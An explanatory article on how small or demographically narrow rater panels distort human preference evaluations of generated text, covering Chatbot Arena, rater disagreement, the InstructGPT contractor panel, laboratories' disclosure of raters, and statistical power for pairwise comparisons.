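# Small and demographically narrow panels in human preference judgments of generated text

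## What a preference judgment measures and how a panel can mislead

Human preference evaluation compares systems that generate text, such as chatbots, summarisers and translation programs, by asking people to choose the better of two outputs. Developers use these choices to rank systems and to train new ones. They ask people because most generated text has no single correct version to check it against. One article, for example, can have many good summaries. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) found that automatic scores that measure overlap with a reference text track human judgments of quality poorly.

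A rater is a person who judges generated text, and a panel is all the raters in one evaluation. Panels are often small. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a review of text-generation papers in which 39% of papers used between one and five raters. Raters are also often similar to each other, since colleagues and students are the easiest people to recruit. A small panel gives an uncertain estimate, and adding more raters from the same group makes the estimate more precise but can leave it describing the wrong population.

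### From prompts to a preference share

An evaluation begins with a sample of prompts, the questions or instructions that users type. Two systems answer each prompt, and the prompt and its two answers form an item. A rater reads both answers, usually without knowing which system wrote which, and makes a pairwise comparison by choosing the better one or, in many studies, declaring a tie. The evaluator then adds up the choices.

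Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, runs this procedure on a large scale. Visitors type any prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one, or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. They chose comparisons over scores because it would be hard to get so many different people to follow one grading rubric. Earlier research partly supports this choice. In the studies that Gehrmann and colleagues review, raters found numerical scales unintuitive and agreed little when using them, though in two direct tests, scales and comparisons ranked systems in much the same order.

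Raters who compare texts largely decide for themselves what "better" means. One may choose a text for its accuracy and another for its brevity, and both record the same vote. So a judgment measures what one person preferred, for one prompt, on one occasion. Any general claim about the systems comes from aggregating these judgments.

The simplest aggregate is the preference share, the proportion of non-tied judgments that favour one system. Suppose 500 judgments contain 50 ties, 252 votes for A and 198 for B. The preference share for A is 252/450, or 56%. The margin is the share's distance from one half, here 0.06. If there were instead 300 ties, 112 votes for A and 88 for B, the share would still be 56%, even though most of the judgments were ties. The number of ties should therefore be reported with the share.

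With more than two systems, evaluators usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model, which converts pairwise comparisons into one strength score per system. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(a - b))).

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the difference is 0.4, so the probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 60%. If a third system, C, has a score of -0.3, B also beats C about 60% of the time, and the model predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time, even if no rater has compared A with C.

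That economy depends on assumptions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, lists two of them: the comparisons must come from unbiased sampling, and a chain of match-ups must connect every system to every other. The basic formula also has no term for the rater, so it treats votes from a retired nurse in Manila and a programmer in Berlin as draws from the same source. Later extensions add terms for ties and for groups of raters. Chiang and colleagues compute confidence intervals that remain valid in large samples even where the Bradley-Terry formula fits the win rates badly, but those intervals describe only the people who vote on the site.

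### Sampling error and the wrong panel

A hypothetical example can separate the problem of a small panel from that of a narrow one. Half of a population likes detail and half likes brevity, and system B writes longer answers than system A. People who like detail prefer B in 60% of comparisons and people who like brevity prefer it in 40%, so B's preference share across the whole population is 50%.

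If an evaluator recruits only people who like detail and collects one judgment from each, the result will vary around 60% by chance. This variation is called sampling error and is usually measured by the standard error, which for n raters is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4/n. The standard error shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the ten-point gap between 60% and 50% stays the same.

| Raters, one judgment each | Typical 95% interval, only people who like detail | Typical 95% interval, random sample of the population |
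|---|---|---|
| 25 | 41% to 79% | 30% to 70% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 45% to 55% |
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | 49% to 51% |

With 25 raters the narrow panel's interval is so wide that it still contains the true value of 50%. With 400 it no longer does, and with 10,000 the evaluator can report a clear win for B, with a tiny margin of error, in a population that has no preference. (The arithmetic needs a different person behind every judgment. Extra judgments from the same few raters reduce the error by less, because each person has lasting tendencies.)

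Most real panels overrepresent one group without excluding the other. If 80% of the raters like detail, the expected share for B is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%. In general, the bias equals the panel's excess of one group multiplied by the group difference, the gap between the two groups' preference shares. Here that is 30 points of excess times a gap of 0.2, or 6 points. If the two groups had the same preference shares, even a panel drawn entirely from one of them would introduce no bias. How much a narrow panel matters therefore depends on how much the groups differ, which has to be measured.

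Some survey estimates can later be checked against official counts. In spring 2021, a survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey with official counts and showed that by May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses and given tablets if they lacked internet access, came much closer, with 95% intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

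Bradley and colleagues express the damage as a bias-adjusted effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would have had the same average squared error. It was below 10 for the Facebook survey in April 2021. The ordinary effective sample size accounts for lost precision but not for selection bias, a distinction that *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) also draws. In the invented case, a bias of ten points equals the standard error of a random sample of 25, so even an unlimited number of raters who like detail would be no more accurate than 25 random members of the population.

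The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived the identity behind these calculations. The error of a sample average equals ρ × √((1 - f)/f) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the spread of answers in the population. When f is small, even a very small ρ can produce a large error. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the identity to a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The correlation between being in the sample and supporting Donald Trump averaged about -0.0044 across states. In California, with one respondent for roughly every 3,900 votes cast, the square-root term is about 63. With σ near 0.5, a correlation of that size gives an error of 13 or 14 points.

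The pollsters in that case had already matched their respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The unweighted estimates still missed because too few Trump voters answered the surveys, even among people with the same demographic traits. Chooi put the bias-adjusted effective sample size at between 12 and 22 in every state, whether the survey had reached 85 people there or more than 4,000. Elections and vaccination campaigns produce official totals that can reveal such errors. No comparable total exists for which of two chatbot replies people prefer, so the same mistake in a preference study could go unnoticed indefinitely.

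### What disagreement among raters reveals

Evaluators usually check whether preference judgments are sound by measuring how often raters agree. But raters disagree for different reasons. A rater may have been careless. The prompt may have been unclear, so that each answer is right under a different reading. Or two attentive raters who read the prompt the same way may simply want different things.

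Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement between raters in two large collections of preference data. Even with mild differences set aside, raters took opposing sides on 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies ran to 356 and 53 words. The researchers judged that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and concluded that most reflected individual taste rather than error. However, they inferred these causes by reading the items, and when three of them labelled the same examples independently, they agreed only moderately.

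Repeat judgments complicate that conclusion. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and favoured the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues asked 16 people to repeat four labelling tasks, such as spotting offensive language, after two weeks. Participants matched their own earlier label 74.2% of the time and another person's label 66.7% of the time. The study used hard items that had divided earlier annotators, and none of its tasks was a preference comparison. Still, much of the apparent disagreement between people may come from individuals changing their own answers. The data behind *Diverging Preferences* contain no repeat judgments, so a vote for the shorter necklace answer could reflect a stable preference or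 a choice that the same rater would reverse a week later.

Having raters judge the same items again does not separate the causes of disagreement either. Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped that stable disagreement would mark matters of opinion and unstable disagreement ambiguous text. Two researchers then labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two barely agreed on some tasks, and their labels had no significant relation to agreement between raters or to raters' consistency with their own earlier judgments. Reading behaviour provides weaker evidence. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, while going back and forth between the two replies was more common among those who disagreed.

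The standard statistics contain even less of this information. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be calculated for any number of raters and with missing judgments, compares how much raters actually disagree (D_o) with how much they would disagree if they chose at random (D_e). The formula, as James (2026) gives it in *Counting on Consensus*, is 1 - D_o/D_e. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

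Two invented panels show what alpha leaves out. In both, raters choose A and B equally often overall, so D_e is about 0.5.

- In the careless panel, every item has an answer that all attentive raters would choose, but each rater slips on 20% of judgments. Two raters then disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of items.
- In the divided panel nobody slips. The raters come from two equally large camps whose tastes conflict on 64% of items. Two raters picked at random belong to different camps half the time, so they too disagree on 32%.

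Alpha is 1 - 0.32/0.5 = 0.36 for both the careless panel and the divided panel. More raters per item would correct the careless panel's errors, since the slips would cancel out in a majority vote. The divided panel's disagreements are real differences in preference, and a majority vote would record the preference of whichever camp had more members present.

If the evaluator recruits from only one camp, disagreement vanishes and alpha rises to 1, but the evaluator has learned nothing about the other half of the population. High agreement in a uniform panel is evidence only that its members share a standard. James makes the same point about expert panels, which can agree closely and still amplify a shared bias.

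High agreement between annotators can be misleading. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta corrupted the labels in artificial data and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier performed well despite random mistakes, even when agreement was low. When the simulated annotators overused one label, its measured accuracy was too high, in some conditions even with agreement above 0.8, which researchers in the field commonly treated as safe. Reidsma and Carletta advised looking for patterns in who disagrees about what.

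### Too narrow for whom?

A panel can be too narrow only relative to a target population, the people whose preferences the evaluation is meant to describe. The raters who like detail were a bad panel for the whole invented population, but they would be an excellent one for a product that only such people buy. The evaluator has to name the target population because it can't be computed from the judgments. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, by Gehrmann and colleagues, notes that this step is easily overlooked. Researchers have shown that adding annotators reduces bias, but the paper points out that this result assumes the annotators somehow represent the whole world.

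Chiang and colleagues report that they expected Chatbot Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the newest models, and that 77% of the conversations were in English. To check the quality of the votes, they had graduate students at Berkeley rejudge a sample of the comparisons, with instructions to fact-check the answers. The students agreed with the public votes 73% to 83% of the time, which is decent evidence that the voters were paying attention but weak evidence of what people unlike either group would prefer. The results also varied between these two groups. On one pair of models, the stronger won 81% of the time with the site's users and 87% to 89% with the two students, though fact-checking may explain much of that gap.

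Two statistical methods recur in work on this problem. Post-stratification weights each group's result by that group's share of the target population. In the lopsided panel, where 80% preferred detail, counting each half of the population equally would bring that figure back to 50%. Partial pooling estimates each group's result from its own data and the other groups' data, relying more on the other groups when the group is small.

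Post-stratification works only if the panel includes raters from every group and those raters resemble the rest of their group. The election survey failed the second condition. The groups also have to be defined by traits that are related to preferences. The invented population was divided by a taste for detail, which a recruitment form asking for age, gender and nationality would not record. Balancing the panel on age would help only if that taste varied with age. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, report that demographic traits often matter when people judge offensive language, but much less consistently when they judge sentiment or word similarity. They also report that a person's group does not reliably predict that person's own judgments.

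## Two small panels: ten annotators in a multilingual study and the contractors behind InstructGPT

When a study records its raters' nationality, age or gender, readers may mistake one person's choices for the taste of a whole group. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) labels raters by nationality, gender and degree, with "Zh-Male-PhD" meaning a Chinese man studying for a doctorate. Most of the paper is about whether people can tell human writing from machine writing in nine languages. For a smaller part on which they prefer, ten raters judged texts in their native languages: five in Chinese, three in Russian and two in Arabic.

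### What the ten raters chose

For each item, raters could choose the human text, a machine text from the original prompt, a machine text from an improved prompt, or none of them. The study's own annotators had written the improved prompts after identifying what made the machine texts recognizable. These prompts told the model to give specific details, avoid formulaic structure and vary its tone.

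The Chinese raters judged 300 items from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, 300 school essays and 100 emotional questions. The Russian raters judged news and summaries of academic articles, and the Arabic raters judged article summaries and tweets.

Raters preferred the human text in about half of all cases, compared with the third expected if they had picked blindly among the three texts. But individual raters differed widely. On the Zhihu questions, one rater chose the human answer 7 times out of 300 and another chose it 284 times. Together they chose it in 48.5% of cases, so an average near half can conceal opposite preferences. In a panel of five, replacing the first rater with someone like the second would raise the average by about 18 percentage points.

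Wang and colleagues single out the rater they call Zh-Male-postdoc, whose choices differed from those of the other Chinese raters. Among the three Russian raters, Ru-Male-PhD, who had recognised the human text in every pair of news articles, favoured human writing, while the other two, who were less accurate, favoured machine text. Wang and colleagues explain this by proposing that people tend to prefer human writing when they can recognise it, perhaps out of loyalty to their peers, and machine text when they cannot.

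That may be right, but the Chinese results don't fit it well. The five people who took the detection test on Zhihu answers all scored 99% or 100%, so the rater who chose only seven human answers could very probably tell which answers were human. An appendix suggests a more personal reason. Many of the human answers on Zhihu were harsh or sarcastic, and one of the women on the panel preferred sincere and uplifting replies.

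The main text and the appendix also describe some results differently. In the appendix, the Russian raters have similar preferences, and two of four raters favour the machine on the emotional questions, compared with three of four in the main text. In a group of three or four, one person can determine whether the group appears to agree.

### One person behind each label

Suppose a woman chooses the human text in 60% of 300 items and a man chooses it in 40%. The standard error of the gap is about 4 points, so these two people almost certainly differ. It is much harder to say why. Each of them has a rater effect, a lasting personal tendency to favour one kind of text, and the gap combines that with any difference between women and men:

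observed gap = group difference + difference between the two rater effects.

The 20-point difference could come entirely from gender or entirely from personality. Women in general could even like human text 10 points less than men, if the personalities of these two people account for 30 points in the other direction. All three explanations fit the data equally well, and having the pair judge 30,000 items would only measure the difference more precisely. Statisticians call this confounding. No analysis can separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the person because the two always occur together.

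Recruiting more people of each gender does separate them. With twenty women and twenty men, personal tendencies partly cancel out within each group. The differences among the women also show how large a gap can arise between two people of the same gender, which a single woman can't show. (How many people are enough is a question of statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists.)

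In the ten-person panel, for example, raters who shared a nationality, a native language and a field of research ranged from 2% to 95% on the Zhihu questions. With differences that large, a 40-point gap between one Russian man and one Russian woman would be unremarkable. The panel could hardly have been better balanced by gender, because the most even split possible is one man and one woman among two Arabic raters, and two to one among three Russian raters. The Chinese raters also differed in academic degree.

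The study also cannot isolate the effect of nationality, because no two nationalities judged the same items. The Chinese raters read Chinese essays and Zhihu answers, the Russians read Russian news, and the Arabic raters read Arabic tweets. If the Russian raters liked machine text more than the Chinese raters did, the cause could be the readers, the language, the genre or the model that wrote the text, and adding more raters would not show which.

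Wang and colleagues take one result as a sign that annotators' backgrounds influence the results. They asked three Chinese annotators whether the improved prompts had closed the gap between human and machine essays. The two postdocs answered "no" for 78 and 80 of 200 essays and agreed with each other fairly closely, while the third annotator, a female doctoral student, answered "no" for 132 and disagreed with both. However, one annotator who was stricter than the others would produce the same pattern, whatever her gender or degree.

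All 19 annotators in the wider study, 14 men and 5 women, worked or studied in language technology. Wang and colleagues write that they wanted to find the upper limit of human detection and did not try to represent the population. They add that lay people might give different results, that individuals varied substantially, and that future work should recruit more diverse participants. Choosing experts makes sense for detection because each item has a correct answer and experience helps people find it. Preferences have no correct answer, so an expert's preference is one more person's taste, and possibly an unusual one, since these raters had spent weeks or years learning to spot machine writing.

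### How OpenAI chose its contractors

A somewhat larger and far more influential panel helped OpenAI train its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions in early 2022. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the panel consisted of about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI.

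The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which output a rater would prefer, and then trained InstructGPT to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The same small panel that supplied the examples and rankings also carried out the main evaluation, in which they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

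To join the panel, candidates had to do well on four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example toxic, sexual or political ones
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of outputs by overall quality
- the quality of their own answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- the range of topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

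The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement on the first two criteria and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice by judgment. They wanted a team that was alert to the concerns of different groups, and used the fourth criterion partly because they could not legally hire by demographic traits.

Testing agreement on quality removes careless candidates, but it can also remove careful ones with different tastes. If the researchers like detail, an attentive candidate who likes brevity may fall below the cutoff. In the same year, Anthropic, another AI developer, banned a few workers for very poor work but otherwise did not filter by agreement, hoping that varied raters would be as useful as closely checked ones, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

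Ouyang and colleagues later sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people replied. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Gender | 9 men, 8 women, 1 non-binary or other |
| Nationality | 4 Filipino, 4 Bangladeshi, 3 American, and 1 each Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean |
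| Age | 5 aged 18 to 24, 9 aged 25 to 34, 2 aged 35 to 44, 2 aged 45 to 54, 1 aged 55 to 64 |
| Education | 2 with a high school diploma, 10 with an undergraduate degree, 7 with a master's degree |

Percentages make the survey look more reliable than it is. The "22%" who were Filipino were four people, and seven nationalities had one respondent each. Nobody over 64 replied. About half the panel did not answer, so anywhere from 9 to 31 of the 40 contractors could have been men.

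The ethnicity figures are easy to misread. Ten of the 19 respondents chose "Southeast Asian", although only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality. The question had no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshi and Indian contractors probably chose the nearest one. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies publish about their training methods, misreports the resulting 53% as the share of contractors based in Southeast Asia.

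The survey was also anonymous, so we can't link its responses to anyone's judgments. The table describes part of the panel, but it doesn't show whether younger or Filipino contractors preferred different answers.

Contractors who judged the same outputs agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high and compare it with 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier study of summaries. But to save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so most of the training data can't show whether contractors disagreed.

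### Testing the model on new raters

A model trained on data from 40 people may learn their particular tastes, such as a fondness for numbered lists. To check for this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, the held-out raters, who had produced none of the training data. These raters should have liked InstructGPT less if it had learned only the first group's quirks, but they preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did.

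The researchers also divided the raters who produced the training data into five groups. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the held-out group 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for raters whose data they were trained on. Both figures are close to the rate at which contractors agreed with one another.

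Together these are good evidence that InstructGPT's advantage extends to new individuals, but much weaker evidence that it extends to new populations, because the held-out raters came from the same two vendors. In the earlier invented example, a second panel made up only of people who like detail would reproduce the first panel's 60%, even though the population's true share is 50%.

The two groups differed in one respect: the held-out raters had not gone through the screening test. They also liked InstructGPT, which is some evidence that the screening had not created the preference. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened contractors did, which also counts against screening having produced an unusually uniform panel. Still, neither group included people who had never done paid labelling work, so the comparison can't show what those people would prefer.

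How much this matters depends on the size of the win. Suppose people like the contractors make up only a tenth of the target population and prefer InstructGPT 85% of the time. It would lose overall only if everyone else preferred it less than about 46% of the time, a gap of some 39 points between the groups. That seems unlikely in a comparison with GPT-3, which often failed to follow instructions at all. If the contractors preferred InstructGPT only 56% of the time, a gap of about 7 points would be enough to reverse the result. The held-out test therefore supports the claim that InstructGPT was better than its predecessor for most people, but a similar test of two good, closely matched chatbots would be weak evidence of which one most people prefer.

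Ouyang and colleagues write that their method aligned the model with "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and that the contractors clearly do not represent everyone who will use the model or be affected by it. They also point to other sources of narrowness. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Over 96% of the data was in English. A more varied panel would have corrected none of this, because it would still have judged the same prompts by the same instructions.

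### What laboratories now disclose about their raters

Few similar accounts have followed OpenAI's description of its contractors. Chalkidis examined the public documents for six families of models from five companies to learn, among other things, how each company hired, selected and prepared its raters.

| Model family | Most detailed account of raters | Later documents, up to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
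| GPT (OpenAI) | Number, screening and demographic survey, 2022 | Nothing further, including for GPT-5 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Recruitment and demographics, 2022: all based in the US, 68% White, about 80% aged 45 or younger | A general statement that outside platforms manage the workers |
| Gemini (Google) | A remark that some projects consider diversity of gender, age and ethnicity | Nothing further |
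| Llama (Meta) | Screening tests, 2023, with no number of raters or demographics | Nothing further |
| Gemma (Google) and Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing |

Even some of the filled cells are doubtful, because Google's remark may not apply to the people who compared outputs, and Meta's tests may have covered only the people who wrote example answers. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not say how many people made them.

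The silence may be partly due to developers increasingly training models on feedback from other models. But the companies still rely on human preferences. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 list choosing preferred outputs among the tasks of its data workers, and those for Claude 4, from May 2025, contain a similar statement. For the models in the survey, outsiders can't find out whose preferences those are.

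The survey stops at GPT-5, and broader evidence gives little reason to expect much more openness about later models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers' average disclosure score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, and the score covers far more than disclosure about raters.

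Academic papers disclose more, but often omit the details that matter here. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology, after checking that the model agreed with human readers about as well as they agreed with each other. The papers stated how raters were recruited for 90% of tasks, but gave the raters' language proficiency for only 24% and any training for 19%. They also often left out demographic traits. Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that missing details do not prove poor practice, but readers cannot check the practice without them. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than papers that used them to build datasets, and this gap persisted from 2018 to 2025. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the search selected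 papers that mentioned human annotation or evaluation in their titles or abstracts.

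## How many judgments it takes to tell two systems apart

Suppose five people each compare one pair of outputs, and all five prefer system B. If people in general liked the two systems equally, the chance that all five would choose B is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The chance that all five would choose A is the same, so the panel would be unanimous by luck 1 time in 16. That probability, 0.0625, is the two-sided p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, when there is no real preference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so five raters giving one judgment each can never produce a significant result, even for a system that everyone prefers.

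A sixth unanimous rater lowers the p-value to 0.031. But if one of the six dissents, it rises to 0.22, and a panel with one dissenter needs at least nine members to reach significance. An evaluator could halve these p-values by counting only results that favour B, but that is legitimate only if nobody would care about a preference for A. These figures all assume one judgment per person.

### The chance of detecting a real difference

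If 65% of people prefer B, six raters will all choose B with probability 0.65⁶, or about 8%. A six-person study that needs a unanimous result therefore has a statistical power of about 8%, which means it would miss this fairly large preference more than nine times in ten.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) uses the same 65% preference rate to explain statistical power to language technology researchers, who had largely ignored it. Power is about 30% with 25 raters and over 80% with 100. Researchers conventionally treat 80% as adequate.

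Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, which also works for designs too complicated for a simple formula. The evaluator takes four steps:

1. Assume a true preference share, such as 65%, and a number of raters.
2. Have a computer draw thousands of imaginary panels from a population with that share.
3. Run the planned significance test on each panel.
4. Count how often the test is significant and favours the right system.

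The final proportion is the power. The first step is the hardest because the study is trying to find out the true share, so Card and colleagues suggest repeating the simulation for a range of plausible shares. They warn against plugging in the share the study found, which only restates the p-value. They also warn against adding raters until the result becomes significant, because an evaluator who does that for long enough will find a "significant" difference between two identical systems.

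A survey of statistical power in real studies covered 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology. In each comparison, raters scored a new model and the best existing one on a numerical scale. Raters judged 100 items or fewer in 69% of the experiments, and 34% did not report how many ratings each item received. The most common design used three raters and 100 items.

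A realistic simulation of such a study has to include generous and harsh raters, and easy and hard items. Card and colleagues used several large datasets to estimate how much raters and items vary. With the variation typical of most of these datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with much less variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more ratings per item.

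These simulations covered rating scales, not pairwise comparisons, though the wider sample of 97 experiments included 38 direct comparisons of models. Only 24% of the 97 reported any significance test, while 63% marked the best result in bold or with a star, which many readers will have taken as evidence of a real difference.

Even a more objective task needs a large sample to tell similar systems apart. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), raters checked which facts from a reference summary appeared in each system's summary, and they agreed with each other well. But when two systems differed by only one or two points on an automatic score, the power to detect a difference was about 20% with 100 articles and about 50% with 500. According to Liu and colleagues, recent studies of summaries typically used 50 to 100 articles.

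### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power also inflates the results that reach significance. With 25 raters, at least 18 (72%) must choose B for the result to be significant. If the true share is 65%, the result can be significant only when chance raises the observed share by at least seven points. The observed share averages about 76% across all significant results. With 100 raters, the threshold falls to 61% and the average significant result is about 66%, close to the true share. So if journals published only significant results from panels of 25, readers would think B was much more popular than it is.

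Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call a significant result that exaggerates the true effect a Type M (magnitude) error, and one that points in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. For normally distributed estimates, they calculate that significant results overstate the true effect by an average of 12% when power is 80%. Exaggeration starts to be a problem when power falls below 50%, and wrong signs start to be a problem when it falls below about 10%.

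Statistical power can easily fall below 10% when two systems are close. If 52% of people prefer system B to system A and an evaluator asks 100 people, power is only about 5%, and roughly one significant result in eight favours A. Every significant result is at least 0.11 from an even split, more than five times the true margin of 0.02.

Even a large sample can mislead if the true difference is small enough. Gelman and Carlin re-examined a study of 2,972 people that found very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well below one point. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a statistically significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would overstate the difference about 25-fold.

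Gelman and Carlin advise researchers to do this calculation after a study as well as before it, using an effect size from outside evidence. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a later critique, argues that these error rates help neither to design studies nor to interpret them, and that it is better to test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size. For preferences, that could mean testing whether B's share is above 52% instead of whether it differs from 50%. This seems more useful, since few pairs of systems are liked exactly equally. But it does not prevent exaggeration, because when only lucky samples can pass a threshold, the results that pass are too large.

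### A formula for the number of judgments

An evaluator does not need simulation for a simple preference share. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies a standard formula derived from the standard error.

When the true share is near one half, the standard error of the observed share is about 1/(2√n), where n is the number of non-tied judgments. The result is significant at the 5% level if the observed share lies more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. A true share exactly at that threshold would give a power of only 50%, since the observed share would fall short about half the time. To raise power to 90%, the true share has to lie another 1.28 standard errors further out. The margin must therefore be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors:

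margin = 3.24/(2√n), which rearranges to n = 3.24²/(4 × margin²) ≈ 2.63/margin².

If judges prefer one system 56% of the time, the margin over an even split is 0.06 and n is 2.63/0.0036, or about 731 judgments. For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28 and the constant falls from 2.63 to 1.96.

| True preference share | Margin | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
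| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 545 | 731 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,052 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,575 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 19,622 | 26,300 |

Halving the margin between two systems quadruples the number of judgments needed to tell them apart, so a panel large enough for one comparison can be far too small for another. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and about 22 independent judgments would be enough to detect a preference that strong. If raters prefer one good chatbot to another only 52% of the time, detecting the difference takes several thousand. Comparing the preferences of two groups of raters takes even more, because both groups' shares are uncertain.

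Ties increase the number of judgments needed. Lee found a median tie rate of 21% among the closest pairs of models on Chatbot Arena. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 930 judgments to get 731 that are not ties.

The formula also does not account for who the raters are. If all 263 raters came from the people who like detail in the earlier invented example, an evaluator would have a 90% chance of finding a significant preference that the population as a whole does not share.

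To choose n, the evaluator needs a guess at the margin, and Lee suggests getting one from a pilot study of 30 to 100 judgments. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a share of 56%, which leads to the figure of 731. But the 95% interval around that share runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true share were 70%, about 66 judgments would suffice, and if it were 50%, no number would be enough. Gelman and Carlin object to this use of small preliminary studies, especially since researchers tend to pursue the pilots that look promising. A pilot of this size can show that a difference is huge, but it can't distinguish 52% from 56%. It is safer to decide which margin would matter in practice and plan for that.

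### Margins on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench

Lee examined the margins in real comparisons, using 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 non-tied votes, and 15 pairs on MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions whose answers were judged mostly by graduate students.

| | Chatbot Arena margin | Judgments needed | MT-Bench margin | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pair | 0.321 | 26 | 0.285 | 32 |
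| Closest quarter begins at | 0.190 | 73 | 0.187 | 75 |
| Closest tenth begins at | 0.082 | 395 | 0.047 | 1,175 |

The typical pair was easy to separate. At the median margin of 0.321, one model won 82% of the time. Lee attributes this partly to selection, since pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. A developer comparing a new version of a model with the previous one will often see a much smaller margin.

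Six of the 34 Arena pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. Lee writes in the introduction that such margins require at least 500 judgments, but the formula gives only 263 for a margin of 0.10. The figure of 500 corresponds to a margin of 0.072, the median of the six pairs. On MT-Bench, three of the 15 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and their median margin of 0.037 requires nearly 1,900 judgments. Such close pairs were more common on BigCodeArena, where people compare programs after running them. They made up 27 of its 66 pairs, but some had as few as ten votes, so their margins are very uncertain.

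Lee argues that carefully chosen prompts, like those on MT-Bench, produce larger margins and so need fewer judgments. The evidence is mixed. Results varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, and differences between systems were easier to detect there with equal numbers of judgments. But MT-Bench's margins in the table are no larger than the Arena's, and with only 15 pairs their lower end is very uncertain.

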